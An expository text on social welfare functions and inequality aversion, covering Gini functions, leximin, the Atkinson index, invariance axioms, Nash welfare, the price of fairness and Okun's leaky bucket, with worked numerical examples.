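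The Gini index satisfies neither axiom on its own, but *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) turns it into a function that satisfies both by multiplying it by the mean utility and subtracting the product from the mean. For two people, the result depends on the version of the index. The version used earlier, which divides the difference between their utilities by the sum, gives the lower utility. The more common version is half as large and gives a weighted average, with weight 3/4 on the lower utility and 1/4 on the higher.

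Gini functions respond to differences in benefit more abruptly than power means do. In the example of the carer's ten hours, suppose the weights are 2/3 for the worse-off person and 1/3 for the better-off. An hour adds four times as much utility for person 1 as for person 2, which more than offsets the worse-off person's double weight, so person 1 gets all ten hours. If an hour were worth 0.3 to person 1 and 0.2 to person 2, the difference would be too small to offset the double weight, and the best division would equalize their utilities by giving person 1 four hours and person 2 six. A division between these two can be best only if the difference in benefit exactly offsets the double weight.

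### The minimum and leximin

A Gini function with weights (1, 0, ..., 0) is the minimum, which is concave but satisfies only weak Pareto. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "regularized" version that gives a small weight ε to everyone except the worst-off. This version satisfies strong Pareto because any person's gain increases welfare.

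Leximin also satisfies strong Pareto and gives the worse-off absolute priority, but no welfare function can represent it. If a function W did, then for every positive real number x, W(x, x + 2) would be greater than W(x, x + 1), because leximin ranks (x, x + 2) above (x, x + 1). The gaps between these values for different x could not overlap, because leximin always ranks a higher minimum above a lower one. Each gap would therefore contain a different rational number, which is impossible because there are more positive real numbers than rational numbers.

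Concavity compares values of W, so it can't apply to a ranking that has no such values. Quasi-concavity can, because it requires only that a mixture of two profiles never rank below the worse of them. Leximin satisfies it. For any three profiles, a Gini function with weights 1, ε, ε² and so on ranks them exactly as leximin does if ε is small enough. The Gini function is quasi-concave, so leximin is too. How small ε must be depends on the profiles. For example, leximin ranks (4, 4) above (5, 3.999), and the Gini function agrees only if ε is below 0.001.

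The table shows how these functions rank the three outcomes from the opening example.

| Welfare function | A = (10, 1) | B = (5, 4) | C = (4, 4) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 11 | 9 | 8 | A, then B, then C |
| Power mean, p = 1/2 | 4.33 | 4.49 | 4 | B, then A, then C |
| Geometric mean | 3.16 | 4.47 | 4 | B, then C, then A |
| Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 4 | 4.33 | 4 | B, then A and C tied |
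| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 4 | B and C tied, then A |
| Leximin | no value | no value | no value | B, then C, then A |

The Gini function ties A with C because person 1's gain of six units, at a weight of 1/3, balances person 2's loss of three, at a weight of 2/3. All six rules satisfy weak Pareto and quasi-concavity, so the two axioms leave much undecided. Further axioms can narrow the choice to a single family.

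### The equally distributed equivalent and the Atkinson index

The numbers 4.33 and 3.16 for A have a direct interpretation. The equally distributed equivalent of a profile is the utility level e which, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual profile:

W(e, ..., e) = W(u1, ..., un)

If W is continuous and satisfies weak Pareto, exactly one level e gives W(e, ..., e) = W(u). By weak Pareto, W(e, ..., e) rises with e. It is at most W(u) when e is the lowest utility in u and at least W(u) when e is the highest, so by continuity it equals W(u) at some e in that range. Leximin isn't continuous, and B has no such level under it, because B is better than (4, 4) but worse than every equal profile above 4.

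If W is the sum of f(u), the equation becomes f(e) = the average of f(u). With f = √u, the average for A is (3.16 + 1)/2 = 2.08, and squaring this gives e = 4.33. The same steps with any other power show that a power mean is its own equally distributed equivalent. A Gini function whose weights add up to 1 is too.

If W is also anonymous and concave, replacing everyone's utility by the mean cannot make the profile worse, so e is never above the mean. The shortfall measures how much the inequality matters according to W. Atkinson expressed it as a share of the mean:

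I = 1 − e / mean

For A, the mean is 5.5 and the geometric mean is 3.16, so I = 1 − 3.16/5.5 = 0.43. If we judge by the geometric mean, society could give up 43% of the total utility in A without losing welfare, as long as it shared the rest equally.

| Profile | p = 1/2 | Geometric mean | p = −1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (10, 1) | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| B = (5, 4) | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
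| C = (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The index depends on the choice of p, which makes explicit a judgement about how much inequality matters. Economists usually write the parameter as ε = 1 − p, so that a higher value means more aversion to inequality.

Rearranging the formula gives e = mean × (1 − I), which separates the amount of utility from how equally people share it. Welfare depends on both, so minimising I alone violates strong Pareto, just as minimising the Gini index does.

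Atkinson designed the index for incomes, and its value for incomes can differ greatly from its value for utilities. In the earlier example, incomes of 100 and 1 (in thousands of dollars) produced the utilities in A, and welfare was the sum of the fourth roots of income. The equally distributed income is therefore 18.8 and the mean income is 50.5, so the index is 0.63 for incomes, compared with 0.21 for utilities. Both values follow from the same welfare judgement, since an income of 18.8 gives the equally distributed utility of 4.33. The index for incomes is higher because it also reflects the diminishing value of money to each person, so using 0.63 to measure society's aversion to unequal utilities would greatly overstate that aversion.

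### Using both axioms in a learning problem

In *No-Regret Learning for Fair Multi-Agent Social Welfare Optimization*, Zhang, Deo-Campo Vuong and Luo (2024) use both axioms to define a class of welfare functions. Their printed inequality for concavity is reversed, so it defines convexity, but their examples and proofs use the correct version. Their Pareto condition is weaker than weak Pareto, because it requires only that W not fall when nobody loses. They give three examples: the weighted sum, the generalised Gini function and the weighted geometric mean. They note that any mixture of two functions in the class is also in the class. For example, with two people, half the average plus half the minimum is the Gini function with weights of 3/4 and 1/4. They argue that concavity promotes equity, but their class also includes functions that violate anonymity and can favour inequality.

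Their theorem concerns an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among K actions, possibly at random, and then observes how much utility each action would have given each person. Over T rounds, it loses at most about √(KT log T) in welfare compared with the best fixed mixture of actions, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, regardless of the number of people. The proof is difficult mainly because W can be extremely steep, as the geometric mean is near zero. The Pareto condition ensures that none of the slopes are negative, so they can't cancel out. Concavity ensures that the slopes, each multiplied by the person's utility, add up to no more than W(u) − W(0), which is at most 1. At (0.01, 1), for example, the slopes of the geometric mean are 5 and 0.05, but the products add up to only 0.1. They also prove that, despite the geometric mean's concavity, no algorithm can guarantee a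 shrinking average loss for it if the algorithm sees only the results of the action it took and the utilities can change arbitrarily from round to round. *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (Ghosh, 2026) later applies the geometric mean to rewards in successive rounds instead of to different people. Because the geometric mean is concave, taking it within each run and then averaging over runs never gives a higher value than averaging the rewards over runs first.

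## What further axioms leave room for

Many social welfare functions satisfy both strong Pareto and concavity, and they rank A = (10, 1), B = (5, 4) and C = (4, 4) differently. One way to narrow the choice is to ask which comparisons of utility between people are meaningful, because the ranking of outcomes should not depend on meaningless features of the numbers.

An **invariance axiom** requires the ranking of any two profiles to stay the same under every rewriting of the utilities that preserves the information they carry. The less information the utilities carry, the more rewritings preserve it, and the fewer rankings satisfy the axiom.

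Some of these axioms rule out inequality aversion. We call a ranking strictly inequality-averse if every transfer covered by the transfer principle improves the outcome, as it does under every anonymous, strictly concave W.

### No comparison between people

Suppose each person's utilities show only how that person ranks the outcomes. We can then apply a different increasing function to each person's numbers without losing anything. Arrow's theorem, restated for utilities, implies that any ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and this invariance axiom has a dictator, someone whose strict preference always becomes society's. For two people the proof is short:

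1. Moving from B to A raises person 1 from 5 to 10 and lowers person 2 from 4 to 1.
2. Some increasing function turns 5 and 10 into any other two numbers in the same order, and another does the same for 1 and 4. Every choice in which person 1 gains and person 2 loses is therefore a rewriting of this one, so society must settle them all in the same way.
3. Society cannot be indifferent in all of them. If A and (11, 2) were both exactly as good as B, they would be as good as each other, but (11, 2) is better than A for both people.
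4. So one of the two people wins every conflict.

Under strong Pareto, a second person decides whenever the dictator is indifferent, a third decides if the second is also indifferent, and so on, so the ranking is never anonymous.

Von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities don't help, although they let us compare the sizes of one person's gains. With them, the only harmless rewritings are changes of each person's unit and zero. But comparing two outcomes involves only two numbers per person, and a change of unit and zero can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order, so step 2 still holds. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) point out in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* that a meaningful comparison of gains takes at least three measurements.

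They also show that a shared zero does not help if people's units remain separate and the zero is arbitrary. For example, we can divide person 1's utilities by 11 and add 1 to everyone's, then multiply person 1's by 11 and subtract 1 from everyone's. Each step moves the zero by the same amount for both people, but the two steps together add 10 to person 1's utilities and leave person 2's unchanged.

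Hammond (1976) argues in *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons* that there can be no ethical measure of income inequality without comparisons between people. Such a measure corresponds to a social ranking of income distributions, and without those comparisons only dictatorial rankings are possible. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2001) note in *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* that this also rules out the ordinary utilitarian case for equal incomes, which adds up concave utilities of income. They add that a dictator's choices need not be bad, since an altruistic dictator might favour equality. But equality would then depend on that person's taste for it.

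### Comparable gains

Now suppose a unit of utility means the same for everyone, but each person's zero is arbitrary. We can multiply all utilities by one positive number and add a separate constant to each person's. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that, given welfarism, the plain sum is the only anonymous, strongly Paretian ranking that is invariant to these changes. Their proof adapts an argument by the mathematician John Milnor about decisions under uncertainty. Here it is for A and B:

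1. Compare A with (6, 5), which has the same total. By anonymity, we can list each profile from lowest to highest, as (1, 10) and (5, 6).
2. Subtract 1 from the first number in both lists and 6 from the second. This leaves (0, 4) and (4, 0), and by invariance the comparison is unchanged.
3. By anonymity, (0, 4) and (4, 0) are equally good, so A is exactly as good as (6, 5).
4. By strong Pareto, (6, 5) is better than B, so A is better than B.

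Repeating the sorting and subtracting shows that any two profiles with the same total are equally good, however many people there are. D'Aspremont shows that, without full anonymity, the rules that remain are weighted sums with positive weights if, for every two people, society is indifferent in at least one conflict between them.

Inequality aversion is impossible here. Suppose W ranks (5, 5) above (8, 2). If we add 6 to person 2's utility in both profiles, W must still rank them in the same order, which now puts the unequal profile (5, 11) above the equal profile (8, 8).

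This supports utilitarianism less than it may appear to. d'Aspremont and Gevers acknowledge that the invariance axiom builds in the sum's insensitivity to distribution. If every zero is arbitrary, nothing in the numbers (8, 2) shows that person 2 is worse off, so no rule could give person 2 priority. Someone who thinks we can tell who is worse off has no reason to accept the axiom on grounds of ignorance.

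One can also accept the axiom that individual starting points are irrelevant as a judgement about fairness, which needs its own defence. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) applies these theorems to engineering systems, and mentions the decision whether a traffic controller should favour vehicles that have already accumulated delay. A controller who does not favour them treats each driver's starting point as irrelevant, which leads to minimising a sum of delays.

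### Comparable levels

Suppose instead that the numbers show who is better off than whom, but not by how much. We can then apply any increasing function to them, as long as it is the same for everyone.

Person 2 is worse off than person 1 in both A and B, but does better in B than in A. The four utilities are 1, 4, 5 and 10, and some increasing function turns them into 1, 1.001, 1.002 and 1,000. So if B is better than A, (1.002, 1.001) must be better than (1000, 1), which means that a gain of a thousandth for the worse-off person outweighs a loss of almost a thousand for the other.

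With more than two people, the function also changes the utilities of everyone else, so we need separability to ignore the people the conflict doesn't affect. d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and this invariance axiom leave only two rankings. Either the worse-off person wins every conflict of this kind, which gives leximin, or the better-off person always wins, which gives leximax. Requiring the worse-off person to win at least one such conflict excludes leximax.

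Leximin can also be derived without an invariance axiom. Hammond equity applies when two outcomes differ only for two people, one of whom is worse off than the other in both. If the two people disagree about which outcome is better, the outcome the worse-off person prefers must be at least as good. According to Bosmans and Ooghe, Peter Hammond showed in 1976 that leximin is the only criterion that satisfies Hammond equity, anonymity and strong Pareto. For example, C is better than A because Hammond equity ranks (3, 2) at least as high as A, and strong Pareto ranks C above (3, 2).

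Hammond equity applies only to conflicts between two people, but it is still open to a common objection to leximin, that a tiny gain for the worst-off person can outweigh large losses for many others. *Equity in Two Person Situations* (Hammond 1979) shows that equity in such conflicts extends to the whole society. Imagine one person at 1 and a million people at 10. Lower one of the million to 1.002 and raise the worst-off person by a billionth of a unit. Hammond equity allows this. Repeating the change for the rest of the million, one at a time, leaves the worst-off person at 1.001 and everyone else at 1.002. Anyone who rejects that outcome has to reject at least one of the steps, and in each step one person loses most of their utility so that the worst-off person can gain a billionth of a unit.

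d'Aspremont reports that even without separability, strong Pareto, anonymity and comparable levels imply a dictatorship of some rank, such as the lowest, the median or the highest. The transfer principle rules out every rank except the lowest. If the median decides, for example, moving 2.5 units from the second person to the first in (0, 5, 5) gives (2.5, 2.5, 5), which ranks lower because the median falls from 5 to 2.5. So if only levels are comparable, either the worst-off person gets absolute priority or some transfers that reduce inequality count as worse.

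The plain sum and leximin satisfy all the same axioms except the two about invariance. d'Aspremont calls it disturbing that invariance can explain the whole difference between them. A better reading is that each invariance axiom forbids the information that the other rule uses, since it would be strange if utilitarians and followers of the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice inspired leximin, disagreed only about measurement. If we know both who is worse off and who gains more, we can't justify either axiom by saying that we lack the information. d'Aspremont and Gevers think that once we allow comparisons between people, it is natural to assume that both levels and gains are comparable.

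### Comparable levels and gains

Suppose, then, that everyone's utility has the same unit and the same zero, but that both are arbitrary, as with temperatures in Celsius. The harmless changes are to multiply everyone's utilities by one positive number and to add one constant to them all. More rankings survive, including the generalised Gini functions. d'Aspremont cites a theorem by the economist Kevin Roberts that describes the possibilities. Given weak Pareto, one profile is better than another if it has the higher value of

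(average utility) + g(each person's distance from the average)

where g is a function that doubles when all the distances double. If g is zero, this is the average. If g is half the distance from the average down to the lowest utility, counted as a negative number, the result is half the average plus half the minimum. So strict inequality aversion is possible, and a Gini function has it when its weights fall strictly from the lowest rank to the highest.

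Adding separability removes nearly all of this freedom. Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that, for three or more people, strong Pareto, anonymity, separability and the requirement that a worse-off person's interests sometimes prevail over a better-off person's leave only leximin and rankings that always prefer a higher total, which may differ in how they break ties between equal totals. Continuity excludes leximin, and Eric Maskin proved that ranking by the plain sum is then the only option left.

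With three or more people, every continuous, separable and strongly Paretian ranking can be represented by a sum of f(u) across people, though f may differ between people if anonymity fails. As earlier examples showed, adding a constant to everyone's utility can change the ranking given by the sum of square roots, and changing the unit can change the ranking given by Kolm's functions. Other powers below 1 have the same problem as the square root. Only a linear f keeps the ranking the same under both changes.

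Anyone who wants a social ranking to be separable, continuous and inequality-averse has to claim that the zero or the unit of utility is more than a convention.

### A meaningful zero

If the zero of the utility scale is meaningful and only the common unit is arbitrary, we can say that one person is twice as well off as another. Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proved that for three or more people with positive utilities, strong Pareto, continuity, separability and invariance to a common change of unit leave only the power means, whose weights may differ between people. Anonymity makes the weights equal.

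In a sum of f(u), a small gain to someone with utility 1 is worth f′(1)/f′(2) times as much as the same gain to someone with utility 2. If we double all utilities, the two people have utilities 2 and 4, and this relative value must stay the same. In general, it can depend only on the ratio of the two people's utilities, which requires f′(u) to be a power of u. The inequality aversion index λ is then the same at every level of utility.

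The theorem doesn't determine which power to use. A power mean with p = 2 satisfies all of its conditions, and the transfer principle is needed to exclude values of p above 1. Every power mean with p below 1 is strictly inequality-averse, so many power means satisfy both Pareto optimality and concavity, as long as everyone's utility is always positive.

Negative utilities change the picture considerably. d'Aspremont gives a version of the theorem that covers them, and with anonymity it leaves sums of a function f with

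- f(u) = u^r if u is zero or positive, and
- f(u) = −c × (−u)^r if u is negative,

where r and c are positive. The transfer principle requires f to be concave. Above zero, that means r is at most 1, and below zero, it means r is at least 1. So r must equal 1, and c must be at least 1. What remains is the plain sum with a kink at zero. If zero is a poverty line, as Blackorby and Donaldson suggest it might be, and c is 2, then raising someone from −1 to 0 is worth twice as much as raising someone from 0 to 1. But inequality among people who are all above the line doesn't matter at all, however large it is.

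If the unit is meaningful and the zero is not, the same conditions lead to Kolm's functions, with the plain sum as a limiting case. When the unit is arbitrary, it is reasonable for an invariance axiom to exclude these functions, even though the ranking doesn't change if we divide k by ten whenever we multiply utilities by ten. Someone still has to justify k = 0.1 on the original scale, which requires thinking that a gap of ten units, say, has a particular ethical significance, and therefore that the unit is meaningful.

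### Separate units and a fixed worst point

Nash welfare needs a zero for each person but no common unit. Nakamura and Kaneko (1979), in *The Nash Social Welfare Function*, derive it by assuming that one distinguished outcome, which they call the origin, is among the worst possible for everybody. We can measure each person's utility as a gain over this outcome, and multiply each person's gains by a different positive number without losing information. The argument for positive gains parallels the one for the sum:

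1. By anonymity, (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally good.
2. Multiplying person 1's utilities by 5 turns these into (10, 1) and (5, 2), so A is exactly as good as (5, 2).
3. By strong Pareto, B is better than (5, 2), so B is better than A.

For any number of people, any two profiles with the same product of utilities are equally good. Taking logarithms turns each person's multiplier into an added constant, so we can sort and subtract the logarithms as we did the utilities before.

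Earlier, measuring each person's utility in its own unit led to dictatorship when the zero could also move. Here, the worst outcome gives each person a third measurement, alongside the two outcomes being compared, which makes their gains meaningful. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because he required society to compare two outcomes without reference to any other. Shilov and colleagues explicitly replace his condition with one that lets every comparison refer to a fixed benchmark.

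The ranking can then depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. If we learn that the worst outcome would be worse for person 2 than we had thought, that person's zero shifts, which can reverse the product's ranking of A and B, as shown earlier.

Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects that a tiny, perhaps barely perceptible, change for someone with very low welfare could outweigh enormous changes for others. For example, Nash welfare increases when one person rises from 0.001 to 0.002 and another falls from 1,000 to 501. This is a good objection if a utility of 0.002 feels much the same as 0.001, but not if the numbers mean that one life is twice as good as the other. The objection also depends on the choice of function, since the sum of square roots increases with the same gain only if the person at 1,000 loses less than about 0.8 units.

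### Inequality aversion that depends on welfare

Power means, Nash welfare and Gini functions all rank two profiles the same way after every utility in both is halved. Echenique and colleagues think this is a mistake, because people may reasonably care either more or less about inequality when everyone is badly off.

Their triage example shows why such a rule is hard to write down. Suppose there is one ventilator for two patients, and it would raise either the weaker patient's chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.6 or the stronger patient's from 0.5 to 1. The planner maximises the average chance in a crisis and the minimum chance in normal times, where a crisis means that welfare is below 0.6.

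- If it is a crisis, the stronger patient gets the ventilator. The chances are (0.3, 1), and the average is 0.65, so it isn't a crisis.
- If it isn't a crisis, the weaker patient gets it. The chances are (0.6, 0.5), and the minimum is 0.5, so it is a crisis.

Echenique and colleagues avoid this by requiring the level of welfare that determines the rule to be the level that the rule produces. For each welfare level v, let Π(v) be a set of possible lists of weights for the people in society, with the weights in each list adding up to 1. The welfare of a profile is a level v that satisfies

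v = the smallest value of π1u1 + ... + πnun over all the lists of weights in Π(v)

If Π(v) contains only equal weights, this is the average, and if it contains every possible list of weights, it is the minimum, so a larger set means more concern for the worst-off. If the set grows as v rises, society becomes more averse to inequality as it becomes better off.

The blend of average and minimum used earlier to show that quasi-concavity doesn't imply concavity is a simple case. Its formula, average/(1 + average − minimum), gives 0.48 if the stronger patient gets the ventilator and 0.52 if the weaker one does, so the weaker patient gets it. Now suppose a disaster cuts every chance of survival to a fifth of what it was. The profiles become (0.06, 0.2) and (0.12, 0.1). Welfare is then 0.121 if the stronger patient gets the ventilator and 0.109 if the weaker one does, so the stronger patient gets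 it. Under any power mean or Gini function, the same patient would get the ventilator before and after the disaster.

They replace scale invariance with the axiom of increasing inequality aversion. If an unequal profile is better than giving everyone c, it must remain better when all utilities in both profiles shrink in the same proportion. They prove that a continuous ranking has a representation with a growing set Π(v) exactly when it satisfies this axiom, a version of weak Pareto, the mixing axiom described earlier, and one further condition: if a profile is exactly as good as giving everyone c, so is every mixture of the two.

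Decreasing inequality aversion is the opposite axiom. It requires that if we prefer an unequal distribution of utilities to an equal one, we still prefer it when all utilities are scaled up. For example, we might prefer two people earning $50,000 each to one earning $95,000 and the other $25,000, because $25,000 is close to poverty. But if we double the incomes, we might prefer $190,000 and $50,000 to $100,000 each. If we impose both axioms, scaling all utilities by the same factor never changes which distribution we prefer.

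In an extreme case of decreasing aversion, welfare equals the worst-off person's utility until everyone has passed some threshold, and average utility after that. With a threshold of 3, the welfare of (10, 2.99) is 2.99 and that of (10, 3.01) is about 6.5. Such a jump would make decisions depend heavily on tiny errors in measuring the worst-off person's utility.

Triage only partly requires inequality aversion to change with welfare. Echenique and colleagues consider a large population in which ventilators double each patient's chance of survival, from 0.1 for the vulnerable and from 0.5 for the rest. With enough ventilators for half the patients, the rule gives priority to the vulnerable if they make up less than about 19% of patients, and to the others if they make up more. With enough for a fifth, the threshold is 15%. But if there are fewer ventilators than vulnerable patients, someone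 will be left at 0.1 whatever the hospital does, so any fixed blend of average and minimum would also give priority to the stronger patients. That part of the switch follows from scarcity. A welfare-dependent rule is needed only to explain why a hospital would change its priorities when everyone's prospects worsen in proportion, as in the case of the two patients.

The table assumes anonymity throughout, and strong Pareto in every row except the last, which assumes only the weaker version.

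| Axiom added | Functions or rankings that survive | Is strict inequality aversion possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance when utilities are not comparable between people | None | No |
| Invariance when only gains are comparable | Plain sum | No |
| Invariance when only levels are comparable, and separability | Leximin and leximax | Yes, but only with absolute priority for the worst-off (leximin) |
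| Invariance when levels and gains are comparable | Many, including the plain sum, Gini functions and leximin | Yes |
| The same, with separability and continuity, for three or more people | Plain sum | No |
| Invariance when ratios are comparable, with separability and continuity, for three or more people with positive utilities | Power means | Yes, if p is below 1 |
| Invariance when the unit is meaningful but the zero is not, with separability and continuity, for three or more people | Kolm functions and the plain sum | Yes, if k is positive |
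| Invariance to each person's unit, with a fixed worst point and positive gains | Nash welfare | Yes |
| Increasing or decreasing inequality aversion, with the mixing axioms and continuity | Functions whose weights depend on the level of welfare | Yes |

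## How much total utility a concave function gives up

People often describe a trade-off between efficiency and fairness when comparing welfare functions, but by efficiency they usually mean high total utility, not Pareto optimality. Maximizing a concave function may give a lower total than maximizing the sum of utilities, but this doesn't violate the Pareto axiom.

Suppose we divide one unit of a resource between two people, such as an hour of a tutor's time, and it helps person 1 four times as much as person 2. If person 1 gets a share t, the utilities are (4t, 1 − t) and the total is 1 + 3t, so maximizing the total means giving everything to person 1. Maximizing the sum of square roots leaves some for person 2. A little more of the resource adds four times as much utility for person 1 as for person 2, so the best division is where a small gain in utility counts four times as much for person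 2. With square roots, this happens when person 1 has 16 times as much utility, at (3.2, 0.2).

| Welfare function | Person 1's share | Utilities | Total | Price of fairness | Price of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Sum of √u | 0.8 | (3.2, 0.2) | 3.4 | 15% | 75% |
| Nash welfare | 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | 2.5 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Sum of −1/u | 0.33 | (1.33, 0.67) | 2 | 50% | 17% |
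| Minimum | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.6 | 60% | 0 |

The **price of fairness** is the share of the highest possible total that a function gives up. For Nash welfare it is (4 − 2.5)/4, or 37.5%. Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis introduced the measure in 2011. Their follow-up, *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012), also measures the opposite loss, the price of efficiency, which is how far the lowest utility falls short of its highest possible level.

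All five choices are Pareto-optimal, since person 1 can gain only if person 2 gets less of the resource. That includes the minimum's choice, even though the minimum satisfies only weak Pareto. To get an outcome that isn't Pareto-optimal, we would have to throw away some of the resource.

Calling the lost utility a "price" makes total utility the benchmark. Someone who accepts Nash welfare won't see choosing (2, 0.5) over (4, 0) as a loss, because (4, 0) has a Nash welfare of zero. The measure also assumes that people can't compensate each other. If person 1 could transfer utility without loss, we could give them the whole resource and have them pass two units of utility to person 2. The result, (2, 2), is better for both than (0.8, 0.8), so nobody would have to choose between a high total and an equal division. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore limit their analysis to cases where such compensation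 isn't feasible, such as allocating organs for transplant.

### The worst case

The loss can be much larger when more people share a resource. Bertsimas and colleagues calculated how large it can get when the set of feasible utility profiles is convex, closed and bounded, and each person's highest feasible utility is the same. For n people, the price of fairness is then at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for Nash welfare and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for the minimum. The bound for the sum of square roots has no such simple formula but is easy to compute.

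| People | Sum of √u | Nash welfare | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| 10 | 34% | 47% | 67% |
| 100 | 64% | 81% | 96% |

For large n, the share of the maximum total utility kept in the worst case shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n^(1/3) for the sum of square roots, 1/√n for Nash welfare and 1/n for the minimum.

The 81% loss occurs in a computer network with ten links of capacity 1 and a hundred users, whose utility is the capacity they can use. Ten users each need a different link, and the other ninety need equal capacity on all ten links. Maximizing the sum gives the first ten users one unit each, for a total of 10, and nothing to the rest. Maximizing Nash welfare gives the first ten 0.1 each and the other ninety 0.01 each, for a total of 1.9. The total falls because every unit that one of the ninety gains takes a unit from each of ten other people. The smaller network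 described earlier, with two links and three users, is the worst case for three people. Maximizing Nash welfare there loses a sixth of the total, and maximizing the minimum loses a quarter.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers the worst-case loss under Nash welfare for two people from the table's 8.6% to 6.7%, and gives a problem that reaches this bound. In that problem, a unit of utility takes 0.73 units of the resource for person 1 and one unit for person 2, and neither can have a utility above 1. Maximizing the sum gives (1, 0.27), and maximizing Nash welfare gives (0.68, 0.5).

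Both assumptions matter. Suppose the only options are (1, 0.01), (0.01, 1) and (0.11, 0.11), which do not form a convex set. The third maximizes Nash welfare, but its total utility is 78% lower than that of either other option. If mixtures were also feasible, (0.505, 0.505) would maximize Nash welfare with no loss of total utility.

The tutor's hour example breaks the assumption of equal maxima, because person 1 could reach 4 and person 2 only 1. That is why maximizing Nash welfare can lose 37.5% of the total, which *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* implies is the worst case for two people with those maxima. If the feasible set is convex, maximizing Nash welfare gives each of n people at least 1/n of their own maximum, however different the maxima are, so with two people it always loses less than half the total. The loss from maximizing the minimum has no such limit. If the hour helped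 person 1 a thousand times as much as person 2, maximizing the minimum would give both a utility of just under 1 and lose 99.8% of the total.

We could make the maxima equal again by dividing person 1's utilities by four. The profile becomes (t, 1 − t), the total is 1 for every t, and the price of fairness is zero. This rescaling is legitimate if the utilities only represent each person's preferences, but not if they are years of life or hours of delay, which we can compare between people. So the price of fairness is meaningful only if we can compare gains between people.

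Some rules rely on this kind of rescaling because their designers doubt such comparisons. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, for example, raises everyone to the same fraction of their own maximum, and would divide the tutor's hour in half. Matt and colleagues recommend it for limiting the output of household solar panels, since a kilowatt may not be worth the same to every household. In their simulation of a small Swiss grid, maximising total generation cuts some households' output much more than others', depending on their electrical distance from the substation. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can instead cut everyone's output in the same proportion.

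### Switching between the minimum and the sum

A planner might want to favour the worse-off person only until it becomes too expensive. John Hooker and H. P. Williams proposed a function for this purpose in 2012. It uses a threshold Δ, measured in units of utility. For two people, it ranks profiles by

W = u1 + u2 − (the gap between them, or Δ if the gap is larger)

If the gap between the two utilities is smaller than Δ, W is twice the lower utility, so it behaves like the minimum. If the gap is larger, W is the sum minus a constant. Setting Δ to zero gives the sum, and a very large Δ makes W behave like the minimum.

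In the example of the tutor's hour, W is 1.6 at (0.8, 0.8) and 4 − Δ at (4, 0). Every division in between gives a lower W than the better of these two, because W isn't quasi-concave. W is therefore highest when person 1 gets the whole hour if Δ is below 2.4, and when the utilities are equal if Δ is above 2.4. The capped penalty in W has the same shape as the one used earlier to separate the transfer principle from concavity.

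With two people, the function still satisfies the transfer principle, as that earlier one did. With three or more, it doesn't. The general version adds up, over all people, the larger of two numbers: the person's utility minus Δ, and the lowest utility in the profile. With Δ = 3:

| Profile | Person 1's term | Person 2's term | Person 3's term | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 10) | 1 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
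| (1, 3, 9) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

Moving one unit from person 3, the richest, to person 2, the second-poorest, lowers W. Person 2 is within Δ of the lowest utility and so counts as 1 in W both before and after the transfer, while person 3's loss counts in full. For the same reason, W is the same at (1, 3, 10) as at (1, 2, 10), which violates strong Pareto.

In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2020) object that combining the sum of utilities with the minimum counts only the worst-off person among the disadvantaged. They combine the sum with leximin instead, maximising a series of functions in turn so that the second-worst-off person also counts, then the third, and so on. A computer solved their test problems in health care and disaster planning in at most 18 seconds for each value of Δ.

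Chen and Hooker prefer a threshold partly because planners can relate it to the problem at hand. They see no obvious way to interpret the inequality aversion index λ apart from its role in the formula. But λ does have a practical interpretation, because it determines how much waste we should accept when we help someone.

### The leaky bucket

The American economist Arthur Okun imagined carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. How much could leak out before we should stop? If W is a sum with a constant λ, a small transfer improves the outcome as long as the giver loses less than

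(giver's utility / recipient's utility)^λ

for each unit the recipient gains. The table converts this into the largest share of a small transfer that may leak away.

| The giver has | λ = 1/2 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much utility | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 times as much | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 16 times as much | 75% | 94% | 99.6% |

Moving the tutor's time from person 1 to person 2 is like carrying utility in a bucket with a 75% leak, because person 1 loses four units for each one that person 2 gains. We should keep moving time to person 2 until the tolerated leak falls to 75%. This happens when person 1 has 16 times as much utility as person 2 if λ = 1/2, four times as much if λ = 1, and twice as much if λ = 2. These are the ratios in the first table of this section.

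The tolerated leak shrinks as the gap between the two people closes, so any given figure applies only to a small transfer. Someone who accepts a 75% leak at the start may want to stop well before the two people are equal.

### Estimates for income

Economists have asked the public versions of Okun's question, but about money rather than utility. Hurley, Mentzakis and Walli-Attaei (2019), in *Inequality Aversion in Income, Health, and Income-related Health*, report that estimates of λ for income are between 0.2 and 0.3 in leaky-bucket studies, and between 2 and 3 in studies that ask people to choose between whole income distributions. When the giver has four times the recipient's income, the first range means tolerating a leak of about a quarter to a third, and the second a leak of 94% to 98%.

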